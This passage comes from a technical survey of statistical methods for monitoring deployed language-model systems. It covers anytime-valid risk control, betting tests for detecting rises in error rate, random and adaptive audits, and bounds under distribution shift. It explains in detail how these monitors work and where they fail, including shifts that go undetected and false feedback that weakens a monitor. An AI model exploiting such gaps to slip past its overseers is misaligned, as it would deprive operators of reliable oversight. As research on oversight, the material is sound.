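The activation probe did no better than the static budget on mathematics, and worse on MMLU-Pro. It was a single linear classifier on one layer, with an AUROC of only about 0.7, so a stronger probe might do better. The static budget does well on MMLU-Pro because Qwen3-8B gets 24% of the questions wrong even with full reasoning, and cutting its reasoning short on those can't lose a correct answer. Over all 15 combinations of model and task, the static budget saved 20.5% of tokens and LearnStop 22.7%. LearnStop's figures apply only if the serving software keeps the reasoning in memory between provisional answers. If the operator has to pay a quarter of the output price to resend it each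 time, LearnStop saves nothing on either task in the table.

The choice of statistical bound mattered more than the choice between these two rules. LearnStop's average saving fell from 22.7% with the exact binomial test to 0.9% with Hoeffding's inequality.

As with Conformal Arbitrage, the limit covers only the accuracy lost relative to an option that uses more compute, in this case full reasoning. Full reasoning gets 24% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, so a rule that meets the 5% limit could get up to 29% wrong.

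## Testing the guarantee while the system is in use

Once a service is running, its operator can collect new labels and use them to recalibrate, which improves the threshold as long as prompts and drafts keep coming from the same distribution. The operator can also use the labels to test whether the promised error rate still holds, which matters most when that distribution may have changed.

### Recalibrating as labels accumulate

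An operator who recalibrates every week on all the labels collected so far needs a guarantee that covers every calibration. Hultberg and colleagues define anytime-valid risk control as the requirement that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most α at every calibration size n.

Their method picks the lowest threshold at which the measured error rate is at most α − γₙ. For losses of zero or one and limits up to 50%, the correction is

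γₙ = 1.44 · √( α(1 − α) · hₙ / n ), where hₙ = 2 log(1 + log₂(n/m)) + log(π²/(6δ)).

Here m, the smallest calibration set size that lets the system release anything, is 53 for a 10% limit and δ = 10%. With 500 prompts, the correction is 4.6 percentage points, so the method allows 26 errors, while the exact binomial calculation for a single calibration allows about 40. With 50,000 prompts, the method allows a measured error rate of 9.5%.

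The correction shrinks like √(log log n / n), slightly more slowly than the √(1/n) of a single calibration. A margin for a single calibration is a fixed number of standard errors, about 1.3 for 90% confidence. But as a sample grows, the measured rate keeps drifting above and below the true one. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest of these swings are about √(2 log log n) standard errors, which is 2.0 at 1,000 examples and 2.3 at a million. They eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors, so an operator who keeps recalibrating with such a margin will at some point choose a threshold that is too lenient. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is certain to happen with any correction that shrinks faster than theirs.

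In the running example, 4% of prompts receive a wrong answer. To certify a 5% limit on this rate with 90% confidence, an operator needs roughly 900 prompts for a single calibration and 6,600 for a guarantee at every calibration size.

This method needs a monotone loss, so it covers the released-and-wrong rate but not released risk. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) handles released risk by running the betting test from calibration separately for each candidate threshold and using the most lenient threshold that has passed. Its main example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. Each bet depends only on earlier results, so the hospital may update the model between prompts.

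The number of prompts needed grows with log(1/δ) and with the inverse square of the safety margin, which is the release rate times the gap between α and the released risk. Khosravi and Huo prove that no test can improve on this growth rate. With 15 thresholds sharing δ = 10%, the running example would need about 13,000 prompts to certify its 6% limit.

Passing the test shows that a threshold was safe at some point, but it may since have become unsafe. The bound on released risk therefore also assumes limited drift, and it allows an excess above α that shrinks as the system releases more outputs. In experiments that included models updated during use, the method was the only one of ten that met the validity criterion and kept releasing outputs in every setting. The method also needs the check's verdict on withheld drafts. It is most useful when the check is slow, because if the check finishes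 before release, the hospital can block every draft that fails.

### Betting that the limit has been broken

To test whether the promised rate still holds, the operator can reverse the bet used in calibration. The gambler now bets that released risk is above α, and each labelled output multiplies the wealth by

1 + κ(r − α),

where r is one for a wrong output and zero for a correct one, and the operator chooses κ before seeing the label. If the risk is at most α, no bet makes money on average, so by Ville's inequality the wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this test without assuming anything about how the data change.

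With α = 6% and κ = 1.06, a wrong output doubles the wealth and a correct one reduces it by 6.4%. If released risk is 12%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

0.12 · log 2 + 0.88 · log 0.936 = 0.0251

per label. For δ = 1%, the wealth has to reach 100, whose logarithm is 4.61, so an alarm takes about 183 labelled outputs. If the operator audits 1% of released outputs at random, some 18,000 users will have received an answer by then.

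Smaller increases take much longer to detect. If the risk rises only to 8%, even the best bet needs about 1,430 labels, and the bet designed for 12% loses money on average. The operator can cover both cases by putting half of the starting money on each bet. This delays the alarm at 12% by only about 28 labels, because the winning bet has to double its money one more time.

The figure of 183 also assumes the risk is already 12% when the test begins. If the system first runs for 1,000 labels at its usual 5.3%, the gambler loses almost everything and needs about 1,000 further labels to get back to one unit. To avoid this, the operator can open a new account every 100 labels, with the k-th account receiving 1/(k(k + 1)) of the original unit. These shares add up to one, so the same limit on false alarms still applies to the total wealth. An account opened at label 1,001 starts with 1/132 of a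 unit and reaches 100 units about 380 labels later.

Another option is to accept occasional false alarms and control how often they happen. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes starting a new test at every example and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ examples. For an average of at least 20,000 labels between false alarms, δ has to be 1/20,000, and detecting a rise to 12% then takes about 390 labels.

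An operator can run the betting test on several thresholds at once, but Timans and colleagues warn that their false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately. The guarantee doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to a threshold that hasn't yet triggered an alarm. Having no alarms is also weak evidence of safety, since there may be too few labels to detect a problem.

### Tests for any change

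A conformal test martingale tests whether the data are exchangeable. It scores how unusual each new example is and compares the score with those of earlier examples. Let p be the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

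A gambler can then bet that p will be low, for example by multiplying the wealth by 1.5 − p. This factor averages 1 if the data are exchangeable. If new examples become more unusual and p averages 0.3, the factor averages 1.2 and the wealth tends to grow. If the data are exchangeable, an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of going off, however long the test runs.

If the scores come from the prompts or the monitor, the test needs no labels and can use all traffic, but it may react to a harmless change or even an improvement. If the generator's base error fell from 20% to 10%, the monitor would accept 83% of drafts instead of 76%, and the test could raise an alarm although released risk had fallen to 2.4%. The test can also miss a harmful change. If base error stayed at 20% but the monitor's true-accept rate fell from 90% to 85% and its false-accept rate rose from 20% to 40%, the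 monitor would still accept 76% of drafts. A test that uses only its verdicts would not detect the change, although released risk would have risen to 10.5%.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents tests designed to ignore changes that a model can handle. The main test uses labels and gives more weight to earlier examples that resemble the new inputs. If a hospital starts seeing younger patients, for instance, the test compares them mainly with earlier young patients. It raises an alarm if the relationship between inputs and labels changes, or if the new inputs are too different for reweighting to work. A second test uses only the inputs. It determines when reweighting begins and helps identify which of the two problems caused an alarm.

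On medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of inputs in a way that made the model's prediction intervals more reliable. The standard test still raised an alarm, but the weighted test did not. They also compared the weighted test, under harmful changes, with a betting test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often the intervals miss the true value. Both tests had a 1% false-alarm limit.

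| Data | Weighted test: examples before alarm | Tracking errors: examples before alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The weighted test was faster partly because it uses how unusual each example is, while the other test records only whether the interval missed. The comparison doesn't show which test is better when many changes are harmless. These experiments also used small neural networks on tables of numbers, which are far simpler than a language model's answers.

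The theory in the first four versions of *WATCH* mistakenly omitted one condition of the guarantee, which is that each new example must not depend on the order of earlier ones once their values are known. Prinster and colleagues have since added this condition and report that it holds under the assumptions of their main test. The test still relies on an estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed, so a poor estimate can itself cause an alarm.

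### Tests for harmful change

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test compares error rates directly, using an upper confidence bound on the rate before deployment and a lower bound, valid at all times, on the average rate since. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. Prompts may change in any way without causing an alarm, as long as the error rate does not rise too far.

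They tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Of the image distortions they tried, only shifting the digits to a different position consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten-point tolerance. To a person, this looks like the mildest change, so an operator who judged the harm by looking at the inputs would probably have worried about a different distortion.

This test averages over the whole period since deployment, so it reacts slowly when risk rises after a good start. If a system releases 10,000 outputs at 5.3% risk and the risk then jumps to 12%, the average does not pass 6% until about 1,200 outputs later. Until then there is nothing for the test to detect, even if every output has a label. A betting test with new accounts checks for a recent rise instead.

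Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model that predicts where the first will make large errors. They choose a cut-off on labelled data, then watch whether the share of examples scoring above it rises. The second model only needs to rank errors roughly. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in error size, but usually at least three-quarters of the examples it flagged in production had large errors.

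The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of all examples that are flagged by mistake does not rise after deployment. An unfamiliar style of prompt could break this assumption if the generator handled it well but the second model did not. If the system already has a monitor, the second model would also have to detect errors the monitor missed, because the monitor has withheld the others.

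### Labels that are missing, selective or late

An operator can test released risk without labels for abstentions, but needs those labels to relax the threshold, because a more lenient threshold would release some of the drafts now withheld. Kotte proves that if a system gets labels only for the outputs it releases, and the data may change arbitrarily, no method that sometimes releases outputs can guarantee a limit on released risk at all times. Once such a system stops releasing outputs, it gets no evidence that it is safe to resume.

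Kotte compared methods on 16 cases where calibration used one dataset and deployment another. A fixed threshold exceeded the 10% error limit in 14 cases, while a betting monitor that also received labels for withheld outputs exceeded it in none. An operator can get these labels by having reviewers check a random sample of withheld drafts, without showing them to users. The base error was at least 40% in every case, so any system that met the limit had to withhold at least a third of its outputs.

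User feedback is selective in a different way. Suppose 6% of released answers are wrong, and users rate 20% of the wrong answers but only 2% of the correct ones. About 39% of rated answers are then wrong, and a betting test on the ratings would soon raise a false alarm. Complaint counts can also hide an increase in errors. If errors double from 6% to 12% of answers but become more convincing, so that users notice 4% of them instead of 10%, complaints fall from 60 to 48 per 10,000 answers. Users who want to weaken the monitor may also submit false feedback.

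Sometimes the correct answer is known only long after the decision. Solozobov (2026) calls this delay a blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. Banks often learn that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, and medical outcomes can take months or years. In simulations on about 590,000 transactions with blind periods of 30 to 180 days, Solozobov's label-free indicators detected every change that affected the inputs. They missed changes in which the same kinds of payment became more or less likely to be fraudulent.

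Late labels also bias the test if errors are found sooner than correct answers are confirmed. A bank may hear about fraud within a week but treat a payment as genuine only after 60 days without a complaint. If it added labels to the betting test as they came in, the first ones would nearly all be frauds. It should instead wait 60 days before adding the label for any payment, which avoids the bias but delays the alarm. If a service releases 10,000 outputs a day and waits 30 days for labels, it will release 300,000 outputs after a change before the test receives a label for any of them. At 12% risk, about 36,000 of those outputs would be wrong.

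### What random audits cost

Random audits avoid the bias in user feedback. The operator randomly selects each released output for labelling with a known probability, independently of whether it is correct. Audited outputs then have the same expected error rate as all released outputs, and the betting test is valid again. Reviewers must label every selected output, including the difficult ones. If they can't decide, counting the output as wrong keeps the test from missing a rise in errors but causes more false alarms.

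The number of labels needed for an alarm does not depend on how much traffic there is, but the delay does. For a service that releases 10,000 outputs a day, a rise from 6% to 12% at the start of the test has roughly these consequences:

| Share audited | Labels per day | Time to alarm | Wrong outputs before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 18 days | 22,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.8 days | 2,200 |
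| 10% | 1,000 | 4.4 hours | 220 |

The operator has to pay for the daily labels even when nothing is wrong. Auditing suspicious outputs more often than others can reduce this cost. If an output has probability π of being audited, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + κ(r − α)/π when it is audited and stays the same otherwise. Dividing by π makes up for the outputs that were not audited, so the bet stays fair. The operator has to keep κ small enough that the factor can't be negative.

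Suppose that after the error rate rises to 12%, a fifth of released outputs score just above the threshold, and 40% of these are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. Auditing 2% of the borderline outputs and 0.75% of the rest requires the same number of audits as auditing 1% of everything. With the best bet, the alarm comes after about 13,800 released outputs instead of 18,300.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine audits with cheap labels from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

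judge's error rate on unaudited outputs + (true rate − judge's rate on audited outputs).

Suppose a language model judge flags errors in 4% of 10,000 outputs. In a random audit, people find errors in 6% of outputs and the judge in 3.5%, so the difference of 2.5 percentage points is added to the judge's 4%, giving an estimated error rate of 6.5%. This addition corrects the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is, so the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the judge's quality, unlike in the method of Amoukou and colleagues.

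A good judge reduces the number of human labels needed. If its verdicts correlate at 0.7 with the human labels, and unaudited outputs are plentiful, weighting the judge optimally roughly halves the variance of the estimate. A poor judge adds noise, so Zhang and colleagues adjust its weight using earlier data. The combined estimate can also fall below 0 or above 1, which requires a wider confidence bound and offsets some of the gain.

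### Searching for weak spots

Random audits measure the average error rate, but they rarely find a problem confined to a small group of prompts. A human tester would usually look at the first few failures and then try similar cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a search can test the claim that no sizeable group of prompts has an error rate above a given limit. The search can't estimate the average error rate, because the auditor seeks out difficult cases and nobody knows the probability of selecting each one.

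At each step the auditor chooses a group that makes up at least, say, 5% of prompts, draws a case from it at random and bets that the group's error rate exceeds the limit. The auditor may change groups after every result and stop at any time. With a 6% limit and a group suspected of 30% errors, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.30/0.06 = 5, and each correct one by 0.70/0.94 = 0.74. The auditor can report a violation, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, once the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value. If the suspicion is right, this takes only about 11 labels, because the group's error rate is five times the limit.

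In simulations with science questions, an auditor that was told at the start which group was faulty needed as few as 15 to 25 labels. An auditor that had to learn where the errors were needed more, but it still found faults more often than audits planned in advance. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what the categories were.

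Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. A second test can support the conclusion that this auditor did not find a failing group, but only after the auditor has checked a preset number of cases. The conclusion extends to the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that existed. In the simulations, weak auditors often passed faulty systems.

An operator who uses both random audits and adaptive searches should keep their results separate. Suppose released risk is exactly 6%, and the operator combines 183 random audits with 50 cases from an adaptive search, 30% of which are wrong. The combined sample has about 26 errors in 233 outputs, or 11%, which could set off an alarm even though released risk is still 6%.

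## When deployment data differ from calibration data

The guarantee on a calibrated threshold covers only prompts that are exchangeable with the calibration set. Live traffic rarely stays exchangeable for long, even if nobody is trying to defeat the monitor, because users ask new questions and operators update their models. Larger changes can raise the error rate more, and each correction works for only some kinds of change.

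### Where the proof breaks

The proof of conformal risk control compares the operator's threshold with λ′, the threshold someone would choose if they also knew the next prompt's label. Some steps of the proof hold under almost any change in the data. The operator's threshold is still at least λ′, because this requires only that no loss exceed one. A stricter threshold still can't raise the loss on a prompt, unless the operator also changes the release policy, for example by adding redraws. The step that uses exchangeability fails. It requires that λ′ not depend on the order of the examples and that the next prompt be equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples.

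| Change | What fails in the proof |
|---|---|
| New kinds of prompt | The next prompt is no longer equally likely to be any of the n + 1 |
| Repeated or related prompts | The same step fails, even if every prompt on its own has the same distribution |
| A model update, a new system prompt or a new temperature | The same step fails for the losses, because the calibration losses come from a different generator |
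| A threshold tuned on past outputs | λ′ depends on the order, because early examples affect which later ones get labels |

Repeated prompts in the calibration set can break the guarantee, and they are easy to overlook. Suppose a set of 1,000 drafts contains ten different drafts, each copied 100 times, and the operator wants a released-and-wrong rate of at most 5%. The formula allows 49 errors, so the threshold has to reject every wrong draft among the ten. If the next prompt is new and the base error is 20%, the chance that the system releases a wrong answer is 8.3%. This exceeds the 5% target because the formula counts 1,000 independent examples when there are only ten.

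*Split Conformal Prediction and Nonexchangeable Data* (2024) gives time series as a typical case of dependent data, since a model predicts each value from earlier ones. Conversations are similar, because each prompt depends on earlier replies. An operator can often handle this dependence by treating a whole conversation, or all the prompts from one customer, as a single example.

A model update can break the guarantee even if the prompts and the quality of the answers stay the same. A probe multiplies the generator's activations by fixed weights, so an update that changes the activations also changes the scores. If the monitor in the running example accepts 30% of wrong drafts instead of 20%, released risk rises from 5.3% to 7.7%. A new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or a new temperature (the setting for how random its word choices are) can have the same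 effect. In all these cases, the operator can restore the guarantee by running the stored calibration prompts through the changed system, labelling the new drafts and calibrating again. This doesn't help if the deployment prompts have changed.

The last row of the table describes an operator who labels only released outputs and recalibrates on those labels. This month's calibration set then contains only drafts that passed last month's threshold, whereas new drafts have not been filtered. Labelling a random sample of all drafts, including withheld ones, avoids this mismatch.

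### How much a shift can add

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If 3% of traffic consists of a new kind of prompt and the rest is unchanged, the distance is at most 3%. For a loss between zero and one, the average loss at a given threshold can rise by no more than this distance. If the calibration prompts are independent draws from the old distribution and the next prompt is an independent draw from the new one, then

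expected loss on the next prompt ≤ α + TV(old, new).

With a limit of 5% and a distance of 3%, the released-and-wrong rate is at most 8% on average.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound, in which each calibration example Zᵢ may have its own distribution:

expected loss on the next example ≤ α + Σᵢ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁).

This bound adds up the distances instead of averaging them. With 1,000 calibration examples, each at a distance of 3%, it allows an excess of 30, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed one. It also holds only if the examples are independent. With the ten copied drafts, every distance is zero, yet the error rate is 8.3% instead of 5%.

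*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound that averages the distances and also covers dependent data. Let Z be the whole sequence of calibration examples followed by the next one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after swapping the i-th example with the last. If all examples count equally, the guarantee weakens by at most

(1/(n + 1)) · Σᵢ TV(Z, Zⁱ).

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the argument for prediction sets, which involves swapping the next example with the i-th, for each i in turn. The swap does not change λ′, which does not depend on the order of the examples, so the only effect is that the system is evaluated on the i-th example. The expected loss on the next example is therefore at most the expected loss on the i-th plus the distance between the original and swapped sequences. Averaging this bound over all n + 1 positions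 gives α plus the average distance. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the bound is α, as in the ordinary guarantee.

For independent examples, TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped examples. If that distance is 3%, the excess is at most about 6 percentage points. This bound is looser than the simple one, but it doesn't require all calibration examples to come from one distribution. It also holds for the copied drafts, but there it is too loose to be useful, because swapping a copy with a new draft produces a sequence that is easy to tell from the original.

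These bounds are guarantees only if the operator knows the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, and data alone rarely establish that it is small. If the share of drafts the monitor accepts moves from 76% to 80%, the distance is at least four percentage points. It could be far larger, and samples rarely rule this out because prompts vary so much that two samples almost never share one. An upper limit has to come from other knowledge, such as the share of traffic that arrives through a new product.

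### Why released risk can rise further

Released risk has the release rate in its denominator, which magnifies the effect of a shift. To see by how much, score each prompt as r − α if the system releases an answer and as zero if it abstains, where r is one for a wrong answer and zero for a correct one. The average score is at most zero if released risk meets its limit. All scores lie between −α and 1 − α, a range of one, so a shift can raise the average by at most the total variation distance. Dividing by the release rate gives

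released risk after the shift ≤ α + TV(old, new) / release rate after the shift.

Suppose 3% of prompts in the running example are of a new kind, and in the worst case the generator gets all of them wrong and the monitor accepts every wrong answer. Out of 1,000 prompts, the system now releases 767 answers, of which about 69 are wrong. The released-and-wrong rate rises from 4% to 6.9%, and released risk rises from 5.3% to 9.0%.

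A more selective system is more exposed to this. If it answered only 20% of the old prompts, also at 5.3% risk, and the monitor were confidently wrong about the same 3% of new prompts, released risk would rise to 18%, because the system would release far fewer correct answers alongside the errors.

The bound describes the worst case, and most shifts do less damage. If the base error doubles to 40% while the monitor's two acceptance rates stay the same, the distance is 20% and the release rate falls to 62%. The bound then allows a released risk of up to 38%, but the actual risk is 12.9%.

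### Weighting the calibration examples

An operator who suspects that older examples are less relevant can give them less weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* uses weights wᵢ between zero and one, fixed in advance, and gives the next example weight one. Each distance in the bound is then multiplied by wᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ). *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends this weighting to conformal risk control.

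Suppose 800 of 1,000 independent calibration prompts are a year old and lie at a distance of 10% from today's traffic, while the other 200 are recent and lie at a distance of 1%. With equal weights, the guarantee weakens by up to 16.4 percentage points. Giving the old prompts a weight of 0.1 reduces this to 7.1 points, and dropping them reduces it to 2.0. Both changes shrink the effective sample, so the threshold varies more from one calibration set to another. The operator also has to guess which examples are close to current traffic. A bad guess loosens the bound, but if the data are exchangeable, the weights don't weaken the average guarantee.

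Importance weighting goes further and can remove the excess altogether, under stronger assumptions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced it for prediction sets. The mix of prompts may change, but the chance of an error on any given prompt must stay the same. Each calibration prompt gets a weight w equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. In the version for general losses by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the operator picks the lowest threshold for which

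( Σᵢ w(Xᵢ)·Lᵢ(λ) + w(x) ) / ( Σᵢ w(Xᵢ) + w(x) ) ≤ α,

where Xᵢ is the i-th calibration prompt, Lᵢ(λ) is its loss and x is the new prompt. As in the ordinary formula, the new prompt counts as an error.

If the 80/20 mix of easy and hard prompts shifts to 60/40, each hard calibration prompt gets a weight of 2 and each easy one a weight of 0.75. The 40 wrong answers among the 1,000 calibration prompts were all on hard prompts, so they count as 80, and the estimated released-and-wrong rate is about 8%. To meet a 5% limit, the operator has to raise the threshold until only 24 wrong answers remain.

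Weighting the calibration data requires overlap, meaning that any prompt possible in deployment must also have been possible in calibration. A prompt that was impossible in calibration has infinite weight, so the system has to abstain. It also has to abstain when the weight is finite but too large. For example, if the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and the error limit is 5%, no threshold can satisfy the formula for a new prompt with a weight above 53, even if there were no errors in calibration.

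Weighting can also reduce the effective sample size of the calibration data. If a kind of prompt made up 1% of calibration but makes up half of deployment, ten of the 1,000 calibration prompts carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size, usually measured as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then only about 40.

The ratios are rarely known. Tibshirani and colleagues note that they can be estimated from unlabelled deployment inputs, and Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using a classifier that distinguishes calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt a probability c of coming from deployment, the prompt's weight is c/(1 − c). The exact guarantee no longer holds with estimated weights. The estimates may also be poor for language models, because a classifier can often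 recognise a prompt's source from irrelevant details of wording, which produces needlessly extreme weights.

Hultberg and colleagues extend their anytime-valid guarantee to shifted data under similar conditions, including overlap and exactly known weights. Their safety margin accounts for the weights. But no choice of weights removes the minimum abstention rate. If the new traffic has a base error of 50%, a system that can only release or withhold drafts must withhold at least 47% of them to keep the error rate among released drafts within 6%.

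### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It moves the threshold after every prompt. For a system that releases drafts scoring at or above λ, the rule is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is one if the system released a wrong answer at step t and zero otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and any other outcome lowers it by 0.001. Nine correct answers or abstentions therefore cancel one error.

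Adding up the changes over T prompts makes all the intermediate thresholds cancel:

λ_T − λ₀ = γ · Σₜ (ℓₜ − α), so average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (γT).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1, because above 1 the system releases nothing and makes no errors, so the threshold falls again. The average loss over T prompts therefore exceeds the target α by at most about 1/(γT), where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, this is one percentage point after 10,000 prompts, however the prompts change. The operator needs a label for every released output, and late labels delay the correction.

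The average counts abstentions as zero loss, so it doesn't limit the error rate among released answers. Suppose the generator is wrong half the time and the monitor can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The rule can settle at a release rate of 20%, so that 10% of all prompts receive a wrong answer. This meets a 10% target, although half of the released answers are wrong. A system can also abstain for a while, which lowers the average, and then release a run of wrong answers without exceeding the target.

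One could change the rule to move the threshold only after a release. The same cancellation then bounds the average error among released outputs, with the number of releases in place of T. But with the useless monitor and a starting threshold of 0.5, the system would release about 125 answers, half of them wrong, before the threshold passed 1. It would then release nothing more, because the threshold could only fall after another release.

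### Kotte's transfer tests

Kotte tested adaptive conformal inference on several kinds of shift. It appeared to help when the data changed gradually. On datasets split by order, with the later part used for testing, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive one missed it in only one. These figures come from an earlier run, and Kotte has since corrected parts of the code.

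The harder test used the 16 transfers between datasets from the previous section, where the limit on released risk was 10%. Six models moved from extracting names in news articles to extracting them in social media posts, and the same six moved from news to Wikipedia. Four models moved from trivia questions to questions that people had typed into Google. The base error on the new data was between 40% and 84%.

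The adaptive threshold did no better than the fixed one. It exceeded the limit in 14 transfers at each of seven step sizes, and the runs that stayed within the limit released almost nothing. The table shows four adaptive runs that illustrate the range of outcomes. The last column is the release rate multiplied by the released risk.

| Run | Base error | Release rate | Released risk | Average loss over all prompts |
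|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, news to social media | 53% | 99% | 53% | 52% |
| Ministral 8B, news to social media | 44% | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Ministral 8B, trivia to Google questions | 79% | 9% | 34% | 3% |
| Qwen 72B, news to social media | 40% | 0% | – | 0% |

In both Ministral runs, the average loss over all prompts was well below 10%, but the error rate among released outputs was above the limit.

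The Qwen 3B run has a different explanation. Kotte's printed rule adds γ(α − ℓₜ), the opposite sign from the rule above, but the system still releases drafts that score above the threshold. An error therefore makes the system more lenient, and an abstention makes it stricter. The results fit this: in eight of the 16 runs the system released at least 90% of its outputs, with released risks between 43% and 73%. If the sign had been correct and the system could have withheld everything, the average loss on the 1,287 social media texts could have exceeded 10% by at most about eight percentage points. The transfers are therefore weak evidence about how well adaptive conformal inference works, but the algebra alone shows that it doesn't guarantee released risk.

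Kotte's abstract also states that the full-feedback monitor, which receives labels even for withheld outputs, "certifies 0/16" on these transfers. Here 0/16 is the number of violations of the limit, not the number of certificates. The monitor avoided violations by abstaining, with a mean abstention rate of 1.00, so users would have received practically no answers.

Kotte explains this by the abstention floor, but the floors ranged from 33% to 83%, so a perfect monitor could have released between 17% and 67% of the outputs. The rest of the abstention must come from scores that ranked the outputs poorly and from a cautious confidence bound. The full-feedback monitor did release outputs on easier tasks, including 65% of one model's outputs on a data-extraction task with a 10% limit, and none of those contained errors. When Kotte relaxed the limit to 40%, the monitor released 56% of Ministral's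 outputs on the transfer from news to social media and stayed within the limit.

### When the operator replaces the generator

Some shifts occur because the operator deploys a new model. The operator can calculate the likelihood ratios that importance weighting needs, because the old and new models both assign a probability to any answer. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratios to decide how far a new model may depart from an old one. A policy here is a model's probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is within the limit, and a new policy π that may perform better but whose risk nobody has measured.

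The method caps the ratio between the two at a limit β. The capped policy gives each output a probability proportional to

min( π(output), β·π₀(output) ).

A very small β yields the safe policy, and a very large one yields the new policy. Suppose that for one prompt the safe model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the new model gives them with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. With β = 2, all three capped values are 0.2, so each answer has a probability of one third after normalization.

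Rejection sampling enforces the cap without computing the probabilities of all possible outputs. The system draws from the new model until it keeps an output. It keeps each draw with probability β·π₀/π, or always if that number is above one. In the example, it always keeps A and B and keeps C a third of the time, so it needs 1.7 draws on average.

To choose β, Prinster and colleagues start with a value that keeps the policy close to the safe one, then raise it. At each β they reweight the losses that the safe policy incurred, using the known ratios, and add one more example with the largest possible weight and a loss of one. They stop at the last β before the weighted average first exceeds α. If C is the only wrong answer in the example and α is 15%, β can rise to about 0.7 with unlimited data. C then has a probability of 15%, compared with 10% under the safe model and 60% under the new one.

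As with thresholds, simply taking the boldest policy that looks safe would favour those whose risk the estimate understates. The stepwise search limits this bias, though the guarantee still has an extra term. For losses between zero and one, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α)·ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one example replaces another. If this change is 0.5% and α is 6%, the extra term is about half a percentage point. The loss itself doesn't need to be monotone.

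Prinster and colleagues tested policy control in two of their main experiments. In one, a learner chose which records to label in three datasets but was not supposed to choose certain records. The method kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unrestricted learner. In the other, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a synthetic version of protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon exceeded 80%. The method kept this share within the chosen limits, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A third experiment filtered false claims out of medical answers with a related calibration rule that changes the threshold instead of the policy. It kept the share of false claims within the target and retained at least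 as many true claims as Learn then Test, often many more.

These tests differ greatly from a large model writing long answers, where the ratios could become a problem. If a new model makes every token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely. With β = 10, rejection sampling would keep such an answer about once in 2,100 draws. The method also requires access to both models' probabilities, and it assumes a stable mix of prompts, so it covers a change of generator but not a change of users.

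### From an average to a confidence level

The guarantee for Conformal Policy Control holds only on average over calibration sets. Over several rounds, it also requires weights that are very hard to calculate. When each new policy learns from data that earlier policies collected, the examples depend on one another, which is called feedback covariate shift. The correct weight of an example is the probability that it would have come last, given all the policies used so far. Calculating it exactly means summing over every possible order of the examples, and 20 examples have about 2.4 billion billion orders. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights, and their theorem doesn't cover the approximation.

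Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They make a table of how probable each example is under each policy, then repeatedly rescale its rows and columns until each adds up to one. The last row gives approximate weights.

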